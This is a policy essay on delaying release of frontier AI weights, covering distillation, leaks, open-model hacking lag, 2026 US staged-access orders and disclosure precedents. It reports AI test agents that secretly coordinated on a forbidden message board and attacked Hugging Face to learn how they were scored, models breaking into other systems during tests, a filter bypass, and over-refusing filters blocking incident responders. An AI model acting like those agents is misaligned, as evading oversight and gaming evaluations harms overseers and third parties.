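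Models also lose their value much faster than Bell's patents did. A developer that used the full four years allowed by the Business Source License would have only just opened the model behind the first ChatGPT by December 2026, and hardly anyone would now choose that model for serious work. A legislature that wants independent users to benefit would need a deadline closer to Heron's 12 months, or a shorter one if models started to lose value even faster.

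## How rival models, copying and leaks cut a delay short

Even a statute with heavy fines binds only the developers it can reach. If the law keeps Heron's weights closed for twelve months and a foreign company publishes a comparable model after five, the last seven months of the delay protect very little. Adversaries can also copy or steal Heron, and a longer delay gives them more time to try.

### Routes to a substitute

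A developer can do least about rivals who build a comparable model themselves, because they need chips, data and skilled staff but no access to the original. Once a rival publishes its model's weights, anyone can download a substitute. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. OpenAI had introduced its first model of that kind only four months earlier and had not published its weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes that DeepSeek also published six smaller models, distilled from R1, that need far less hardware.

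Rivals can save time and money by distilling a hosted model, which means training their own model to imitate its answers. This usually breaks the developer's terms of service. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University trained Alpaca, a small chatbot, on 52,000 examples they had generated with an OpenAI model for less than $500. In the team's own blind comparison, Alpaca's answers won 90 times and the OpenAI model's won 89 times. The test used mostly everyday requests, so it doesn't show that Alpaca matched the OpenAI model's knowledge.

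An outsider has to query a model to distil it. For Heron, outsiders can start doing this in month 3, when hosted access opens to the public, or earlier if someone gets in through a utility's account. The developer can cap requests and close accounts that send them in bulk, but large customers also send requests in bulk.

It is hard to tell how much Chinese models depend on distillation. The White House accused China in July 2026 of stealing from Anthropic, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, complains that Anthropic has shared little technical evidence and would gain commercially if the government banned its Chinese competitors. Western developers also distill Chinese models, according to the investment firm Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, so a broad ban on distillation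 would affect them too.

People need neither money nor skill to benefit from a leak. In February 2023 Meta gave LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use it commercially. About a week later somebody posted a link to the weights on the anonymous forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but users were already sharing the files directly between their computers. Within weeks hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. In January 2024 an employee of a company with early access to the French developer Mistral's models leaked a compressed copy of an older one.

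The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of copies. If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 26% with thirty recipients and 63% with a hundred. Heron's thirty utilities have only hosted access, so they have no weights to leak. A developer therefore has good reason to keep even partners it trusts completely on its own servers.

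Theft from those servers is harder, but RAND's assessment of security against the most capable states suggests that no developer can rule it out. A state that steals the weights also has good reason to hide the theft, so a regulator could spend months protecting weights that the most dangerous adversary already has.

Intruders may not need the weights. Lambert points out that a group of Discord users got into Mythos while Anthropic was limiting it to a small private test. They could use the model only until Anthropic shut them out, which is much less damaging than leaked weights, but a few days of access may be enough to find a serious software flaw.

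### How far open models trail closed ones

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the best measurement of how soon rival open models catch up in hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares two open Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed ones.

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a website or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest suited a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest required more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. The main one, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and a complete attack involves 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model attempted it ten times, with up to 100 million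 tokens per attempt.

| Open model | Closest match on short tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Level with Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI concludes that leading open models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months. The seven-month figure comes from GLM-5.2, which is stronger than V4-Pro. On the network, V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and itself behind the frontier, so it lagged the frontier there by more than seven months.

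The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, but V4-Pro didn't get as far. The short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time allow a fairer comparison. They cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro, though they were presumably the easier tasks.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did little to tune them. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes every model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-guarded company. The study covers only hacking, and AISI used only a few networks. It can't tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The prices came from the models' developers, although AISI ran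 the open models through other suppliers.

AISI's earlier internal tests had put the lag at six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes that AISI has not published those results model by model, so outsiders can't check how much of the narrowing is real.

AISI also warned that its results didn't predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro has since largely settled this. AISI found it comparable to Mythos 5, which Anthropic had on the market by early June, and Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The lag was about five months, even after an unusually large jump. It may be shorter still for general ability. The Centre for Future Generations cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that this lag averages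 about three months.

### Why the lag is not an attacker's waiting time

How long an attacker must wait depends on the route the attacker takes and what else the attack requires, so it can differ from the release lag, which is the time between two product launches.

Suppose open models trail by five months and Heron goes on general sale in month 3, so a comparable open model appears in month 8. With that same five-month lag, different actors could be ready at different times. A criminal group that has to rent machines, adapt the open model and learn to use it might be ready in month 10. A state that stole Heron's weights in month 1 might be ready in month 2, before the public could use Heron. A customer who finds wording that gets past Heron's filters could start in month 3.

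The wait also depends on the task. GLM-5.2 was four months behind closed models on short problems and nearly seven months behind on a long attack, so it could replace them for finding flaws well before it could replace them for breaking into a network unaided. AISI's prices leave out the people who run the attack and the work of getting access to a target. If open models lag by five months, then five months is a reasonable first guess at the average wait for a competent group that relies on them. A good spy agency would wait less time, and most amateurs would wait longer.

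### Short intervals and signs of closing

When Chinese developers do publish the weights of frontier models, they now publish them quickly. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the weights eleven days later, one day ahead of its own schedule, according to the Jamestown Foundation. K3 had a release schedule in the strict sense, because Moonshot fixed the date in advance, and Moonshot kept to it better than xAI did with Grok 3. Moonshot announced a successor, K3.1 Pro, about three months after K3's launch, on 23 October, and published the weights twelve days later. At that pace, Moonshot would publish three more models in the time that a rival held its own back for a year.

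A delay would last longer if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, and there are some signs that they might. In spring 2026 Alibaba and Z.ai both introduced models that customers could use only through hosted access. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes this to the companies' need to make money. In November Alibaba launched its flagship, Qwen4-Max, without publishing the weights. This is weaker evidence of a change, because Alibaba had kept earlier Max models closed too, as the Atlantic Council notes.

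The government's behaviour matters more. In July, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release (CNAS (2026)). On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology but exempts hosted access and anything already public. Exporters of open-source technology would get simplified licences. The draft would also ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

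The exemption for public technology protects models that people can already download. A new model isn't public until its developer publishes it, so the government could probably use the rules to stop a first release. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from October, says the draft may be a shift away from China's long support for open models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, predicts that China's most powerful models won't stay freely downloadable. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is showing it can shut off the supply but isn't doing so now.

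The cautious view fits the record better so far. Webster observes that people have predicted a Chinese crackdown since R1 came out, but the releases have continued. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights while the October draft was still open for public comment. The Jamestown Foundation lists several reasons for China to continue: protection against American chip controls, a larger market for Chinese chips, and influence over technical standards in poorer countries. A developer elsewhere shouldn't plan a twelve-month delay on the assumption that China will close its models. If China does close them, defenders will also lose models like the one Hugging Face's response team needed in July.

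### Weights that few people can run

Most people may still be unable to run a published model. Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations for large AI models, with very fast connections between them. K3's weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes, enough to fill 35 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The remaining memory holds intermediate results for long documents and many simultaneous users. The chips need fast connections because they have to exchange results for every word the model writes. This exchange would be very slow between home computers on the internet.

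Sixty-four accelerators would cost $192 an hour, or about $140,000 a month, at an illustrative price of $3 an hour each. A state or a rich criminal group could easily afford that, but a small hospital couldn't justify it. The hardware requirement is therefore least effective against the most capable attackers. By comparison, the larger gpt-oss model runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip.

But small users don't need their own accelerators to use K3. Any company with enough chips can download the weights and charge for access per query, and competition between such companies is one reason open models are cheap. The company running the model, not Moonshot, decides whether to filter requests or keep logs. Others can also compress or distil a large model to fit on fewer chips, usually with some loss of ability.

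### Who could be made to comply

American law can stop an American developer from publishing, but it can put pressure on Moonshot only by restricting things Moonshot wants from the United States, such as customers and chips. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that China is giving weights away to sell the services around them and make other countries dependent. If so, foreign governments can gain some influence by threatening those sales. The threat would probably work better on Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, than on a company that earns little abroad.

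A government could easily order hosting platforms such as Hugging Face to remove a model, but users could easily turn to other sources. LLaMA spread without these platforms' help, and Alibaba runs a similar platform in China.

Cloud companies are a better target for regulation while the strongest open models need dozens of accelerators. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that governments should drop ineffective export controls and pay more attention to the firms that provide access to models. A company that runs K3 and charges per question can filter requests just as OpenAI does. A company that only rents out machines can check its customers' identities, but it can't easily see which model they run without inspecting their private work. Rules requiring filtering or identity checks would not reach foreign cloud companies or people who own enough chips to run the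 models themselves.

Governments can also control who buys the chips. The US restricts sales of advanced accelerators to China, and AsiaOne credits those controls with helping to keep American companies ahead, though Chinese developers are finding ways around them. In January 2026 the US relaxed the rule for one class of chips, and began reviewing sales to eligible buyers in China case by case instead of presuming refusal. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing one it has already trained. The controls are also one of China's reasons for supporting open weights, so they may both lengthen the lag and encourage publication.

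Export controls on the weights themselves have a different weakness, because a developer may be able to escape them by publishing the model to the whole world. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 restricted exports of certain closed weights but exempted published ones. The Commerce Department announced four months later that it was withdrawing the rule. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The order of 12 June against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 shows how a chokepoint works. It required a licence before any foreigner could use the models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both off for everyone, which nobody can do with K3.

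A government could close the loophole by extending export controls to open models. An analysis in Just Security objects that developers would have to check their users' identities, which would destroy open access and do little about domestic misuse. If a government instead required a licence before publication, American courts might treat weights as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers this unclear and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

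### The dispute over a ban

On 12 July 2026 Lambert predicted that within six months the US would probably ban or indefinitely delay any open model meaningfully better than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. White House officials were reportedly discussing an executive order on open models, though Lambert expected it to cover only Chinese models and government use at first. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials also suggested restricting Chinese models in retaliation for alleged distillation.

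There was still no ban by early December. Moonshot had published K3 and K3.1 Pro, and Americans could download both. Lambert's six months run until mid-January, so the prediction could still come true, but a ban had become politically harder to achieve. The industry letter that Nvidia organised in July eventually drew more than 230 signatories, according to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting a ban and called for compulsory safety tests of sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

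The letter makes a better case than a simple defence of openness would. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the letter acknowledges "real and distinct risks", including altered copies that nobody can trace or withdraw. The letter argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers on 2 December to preserve access to open models because they lower costs across many industries. AISI's prices support the point about costs. But low prices don't justify access to a model that can break into company networks, and they also make attacks cheaper.

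Brookings compares a ban on Chinese models to America's tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices for drivers. That is a fair warning about a ban meant to protect American companies, but it applies much less to one meant to prevent attacks, because no one abroad can use an electric car to attack an American hospital. Tech Policy Press more usefully distinguishes a ban, which it calls a terrible idea, from rules that require developers to reduce foreseeable risks, which it sees no reason to waive for open models.

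In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether anyone could implement a ban. That depends on what the government forbids. It could enforce a ban on publishing against American developers, but according to an article in Just Security on Chinese and American technological power, closing American open models would push the rest of the world towards Chinese ones. A ban on possession would require searches of private computers. A ban on hosting is the most practical, because American cloud companies have a lot to lose, and it would stop many casual users who can't afford 64 accelerators.

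Lambert's main objection applies even to a ban on hosting. If a banned model stays legal in China, a determined attacker can still use it, while law-abiding hospitals and security teams cannot. The objection is strong for state agencies and organised criminals but weaker for opportunistic attackers, who often won't look for a foreign host. A government could exempt vetted defenders from the ban, but it would have to choose and check them quickly enough for the exemption to be useful during an attack.

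## Staged access to frontier models in the United States in 2026

Quickly choosing trustworthy defenders became a practical problem in 2026. Anthropic picked the first users of a powerful new model in April, and the US government began taking part in such choices in June.

### Mythos Preview and its first users

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it kept the model off general sale because of how good it was at finding software flaws. It set up Project Glasswing to let organisations that build or run important software use the model on their own systems first. Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations got access at the start. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports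 that about 200 firms had access by early June.

All of them had hosted access. Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output, but offered up to $100 million in free use, which could cover finding flaws and drafting repairs. It also promised open-source security organisations $4 million in donations, which could pay people to check and install those repairs.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had the most striking early success. It had used an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, to find 22 security flaws, which it fixed in Firefox 148. With an early version of Mythos Preview, it found 271 more, which it fixed in Firefox 150, released in the week of 21 April. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) called the number extraordinary. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote that defenders "finally have a chance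 to win, decisively" (TechRepublic, *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, 2026).

Mozilla may have searched more of the code the second time, so finding twelve times as many flaws doesn't show that the new model was twelve times better. Mozilla repaired the flaws before the public could use Mythos Preview to look for them, which is the purpose of a defender-first window. It was unusually well placed to do this because it controls Firefox's code, employs people to repair it and can send updates to most users automatically.

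### The June order

President Trump signed an executive order on early access to frontier models on 2 June. A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order set the period at 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The arrangement has four steps.

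1. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, runs classified tests of hacking ability and sets the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that definition.
3. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
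4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore apply to the government's access. The wording quoted in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) sets no minimum length for the partners' early access. A developer could follow all four steps and still give power companies the model only one day before everyone else, which would leave those companies almost no time to repair anything.

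Choosing the NSA also creates a conflict of interest. The agency has the expertise to test hacking ability, but it also gathers intelligence by breaking into foreign computers, so it sometimes benefits when a software flaw stays unfixed. A civilian agency would have less reason to withhold the flaws a model finds.

Every step is voluntary, and the order states that it doesn't authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for releasing a model. The law firm WilmerHale concludes in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that developers keep control over when models are publicly released. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, warns that the review periods and partner lists could nonetheless "harden into de facto compliance expectations".

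The disclaimer prevents officials from using the order to create a licensing system, but it doesn't remove powers they already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Two models held back

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had filters that passed requests about hacking and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

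At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received the export-control order that barred foreigners from both models, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic suspended access for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter gave no details of the danger.

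The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's filters. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. If so, the bypass added almost no risk, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. Officials also worried more broadly that a hostile user who got fully past the filters would have the abilities of Mythos 5.

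On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. They were more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the Amazon method in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests. It had also agreed to work with the government on security rules for future models and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks those commitments.

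While Anthropic's models were still offline, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. It was the first time an American administration had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff on 24 June that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

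OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June. It had been showing the model to officials for about a month and knew it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected such tight limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI sent officials the names of possible customers, and officials responded. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions.

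The preview lasted thirteen days, and OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Altman said a "collaborative back and forth" before the release had led to "many changes", as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports. A White House official denied that the government had approved the launch and said that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). This is legally correct, but OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's two best products off the market, so it had a strong reason to accept a voluntary request.

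| Dates in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Who chose the users |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to early June | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, rising to about 200 | Anthropic |
| 9 to 12 June | Fable 5 | The public | No selection |
| 9 to 12 June | Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners | Anthropic |
| 12 to 26 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers | The Commerce Department's order shut out foreigners, and Anthropic then shut out everyone |
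| From 26 June | Mythos 5 | Over 100 US companies and agencies at first | Anthropic, with government approval |
| 26 June to 9 July | GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies at first | OpenAI, with government approval |

The GPT-5.6 preview gave testers time to attack the safeguards and OpenAI time to improve them, but it was far too short to prepare the rest of the world's software. At Commey's baseline rates, defenders would have about an 8% chance of finishing first in a thirteen-day window. OpenAI argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others.

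### Gold Eagle and the August framework

On 14 July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the June order had called for. It collects reports of software flaws from different industries, decides which are most urgent and coordinates checking and repair. The Treasury runs it with help from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, and open-source developers take part, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

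Several companies using the same model will often find the same flaw and report it separately. A clearinghouse like this could combine their reports, so that maintainers receive one report with a priority attached instead of six without one, but somebody would still have to write and install the repair. Gold Eagle was already operating when the White House announced it, though not for the public. The law firm McDonald Hopkins could not tell whether it would ever serve organisations beyond government and critical infrastructure (McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative*).

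On 4 August officials showed the large AI companies the voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. The White House decided not to publish it, so outsiders rely on accounts from people at the meetings. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national-security risk, but apparently doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". During the review, which can last up to 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and even the developer's employees can use it only in limited ways.

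Open-weight models fall outside the framework, which also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Excluding them makes some practical sense for Chinese models. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that a voluntary cooperation scheme "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The US government can't make Moonshot, which develops Kimi, hand over a model before launch, and reviewing the model afterwards wouldn't recall the weights.

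For American models the exclusion is much harder to defend. Suppose Heron's developer planned to publish the weights in month 12. The framework would cover the hosted launch, which the developer can reverse, but not the release of the weights, which is irreversible. A developer that published the weights on the first day would avoid review altogether. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models. If they do, they should put the second review just before the developer publishes the weights, because by then testers will have better tools and months of evidence about how people use the model.

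Some small developers that work with open weights didn't know whether they were allowed to submit a model for government review. They feared losing sales if customers came to prefer closed models that had been reviewed. Others thought that being excluded from government review would help companies that were catching up, since they would have fewer rules to follow. Both effects are possible, because a bank that needs to satisfy its regulator might pay more for a reviewed model, but a start-up with little money probably wouldn't.

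### The September accord and outside auditors

On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for carrying out the accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), a Reuters report. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

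The auditors will therefore start work a month before they have common standards to audit against. That is manageable if they spend January learning how each company operates, but it would be a mistake to treat anything they sign that month as a pass. The companies also hire their own auditors. This is normal in financial auditing, where it has long made auditors reluctant to upset their clients. A public body that assigned auditors to companies would reduce the problem.

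Outside auditors could still fill a gap in the earlier arrangements by examining how a company handles its models throughout development. The August review covers a single, nearly finished model for up to 30 days.

### What defenders repaired in the time gained

Anthropic's restricted release gained the most time and is the only one of these steps with much public evidence about repairs. How much time it gained depends on when the window ended. The public got Fable 5 after about two months, but its filters held back the hacking abilities. Those abilities became available to anyone with enough computing power after almost seven months, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

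As of 22 May, maintainers had repaired 6% of the open-source flaws reported to them, by Anthropic's count. On 2 November, two days before anyone could download K3.1 Pro, Anthropic knew of repairs for 12%. Maintainers had received some of those reports only recently, but most of the known flaws were probably still unrepaired when a comparable model became free to download.

These figures make the programme look worse than it was, because the flaws existed before Anthropic found them. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, the same maintainers would have faced attackers with the same tool seven months earlier. The large companies that Mosk studied also did much better than the volunteers. The window helped organisations like Mozilla that could act on what the model found, but mostly left everybody else with a longer list of unfinished work.

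OpenAI also had a strong model, GPT-5.5, which had made a comparable jump in hacking ability in April. By June, Anthropic itself was describing GPT-5.5 as widely available. Attackers who could get past its safeguards may therefore have had a substitute for much of the window.

### Who was left out

The first partners were mostly large American companies. According to PPC Land, the European Commission did not confirm an agreement on access to Mythos until 1 June, many weeks after Apple and Microsoft had started using it. When the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 on 26 June, the approval covered only American organisations, and Glasswing's international partners had to wait. Foreign hospitals and power companies run much of the same software as American ones, so leaving them out makes little sense as a way to stop attacks. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the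 models a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to develop its own models.

The July break-in at Hugging Face exposed a different gap. The attackers were AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, which OpenAI was running to test their hacking ability. The research organisation METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board they weren't supposed to have, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

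None of the access rules could have prevented this, because they control which customers receive a model and these agents were working inside OpenAI. OpenAI's security researchers traced the behaviour to early May, when agents testing an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. The August framework's limits on internal use might have helped if they had applied then, but they apply only during the review. Officials have asked for models as close to launch as possible, so the riskiest early testing would still happen before the review begins. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models broke into other companies' systems during safety tests.

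Safeguards on hosted models then blocked Hugging Face's response team from using them to analyse its records of the attack. Such refusals are likely with filters like Fable 5's, which Anthropic deliberately set to block many requests that are probably harmless. An investigator's request that includes an attacker's commands can closely resemble one from someone preparing an attack.

GLM-5.2, the open model the team used instead, was some months behind the closed frontier in hacking but still good enough to read the records. This is a strong argument for having some capable open model available, but a weaker one for opening the newest model. Developers could also solve much of the problem by approving incident-response teams in advance for access with fewer filters, though they would have to approve a great many teams because nobody knows which company will be attacked next.

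### The charge of favouritism

Critics called the arrangement a licensing system without rules. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described an "informal" regime with no firm limits on the government's power. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports the fear that, with no published criteria and no appeal, officials could help companies they like and punish companies they don't.

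Anthropic's treatment gives some grounds for suspicion. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted a request to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic then received a binding order that took effect immediately, whereas OpenAI was sent a request and had two weeks of meetings.

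But OpenAI was restricted too, and its first list had about 20 customers, compared with over 100 for Mythos 5. A government that only wanted to hurt Anthropic is unlikely to have delayed its main rival's best model in the same month. The government may also have used different methods because Fable 5 was already on sale when it heard about the bypass and GPT-5.6 wasn't. The administration responds that companies decide when to release their models and that any testing is voluntary, but this is a poor answer to a company that has just received a binding order.

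So the record is equally consistent with retaliation and with a government that was improvising, and outsiders can't tell which is right without seeing the criteria. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because developers could train their models on published ones and attackers might learn from them. But that doesn't justify secrecy about how officials choose trusted partners or what a company can do if it is rejected. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the June order classified the tests and the threshold but not the framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition asked the president on 9 September to publish the framework.

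Officials can also favour some customers over others. The companies in the GPT-5.6 preview could use the model for ordinary programming as well as security, so they had the best tools nearly two weeks before their competitors. That advantage is small, but it would be large if the preview lasted six months. Longer previews should therefore allow only security work, as Heron's schedule does by giving early access only to the software makers and utilities at risk. It is somewhat reassuring that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Google, one of its main competitors.

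The critics disagree about the remedy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to the "de facto licensing regime" itself. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to run the oversight in public, under a proposed statute. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

### The move to open models

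The June restrictions gave customers a reason to look for models that nobody could switch off. In *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, a 9 July AFP story published by Hürriyet Daily News, music-software entrepreneur Haitham Mengad called the loss of Mythos a "powerful moment" for seeing open models as an alternative. On OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch between models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% in January to 33% in June.

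The restrictions can't explain most of that fall, because they began in mid-June. Open models were already attracting customers because they were cheaper, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 around the same time. OpenRouter's customers can also switch unusually easily. The interviews are better evidence that the shutdown itself changed some people's plans, but they come from a few start-ups with little to lose by switching.

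Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told AFP that China wouldn't want models at the level of Mythos to be open either. Four months later, Moonshot published an open model at that level. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks the administration is less afraid of Chinese competition than of a few closed companies dominating AI. That would help explain why it did not restrict open models in August.

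Nothing the government or the companies agreed in 2026 commits anyone to publish a frontier model's weights. The staged releases of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 led only to wider hosted access. The June order and the August framework deal with what happens before a release, and the September accord and its auditors deal with how companies run themselves. *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (Stan, 2026) found that the government's technology strategy, also from August, names 15 critical areas over 24 pages without mentioning open weights. By the end of the year, an American hospital that wanted its own copy of a model as capable as Mythos 5 could get one only from Moonshot.

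## What earlier staged releases of sensitive knowledge achieved

The American arrangements of 2026 are too new to show the effects of staged access over several years, but older cases have longer records. Security researchers routinely delay publishing software flaws. The US government restricted encryption exports for decades. Biologists and officials fought over whether to publish two papers on bird flu. Two rival projects released the human genome under very different rules.

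Four conditions largely explain why some of these delays did more good than others. A delay protects people only while attackers have few substitutes for the withheld knowledge, and the protection lasts only if somebody can deploy a fix in the meantime. People who have to wait also need a gatekeeper they trust and an end date they believe in, or they will look for ways around the delay.

### Software flaws and the 90-day deadline

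For over a decade, Google's researchers reported security flaws privately and let the software's maker choose the publication date. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software.

The team therefore gave makers 90 days to fix a flaw. If a maker missed the deadline, the team published the flaw, though it allowed up to 14 extra days for a fix that was nearly ready. From 2021, if the maker released a fix in time, the team waited another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users could install the fix.

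Google (2015) reported that makers had met the deadline for 85% of the first 154 flaws they repaired, and for 95% of the 73 that the team had reported and makers had repaired since October 2014. The second figure is flattering because it excludes every recent flaw that was still unrepaired when Google published it in February 2015.

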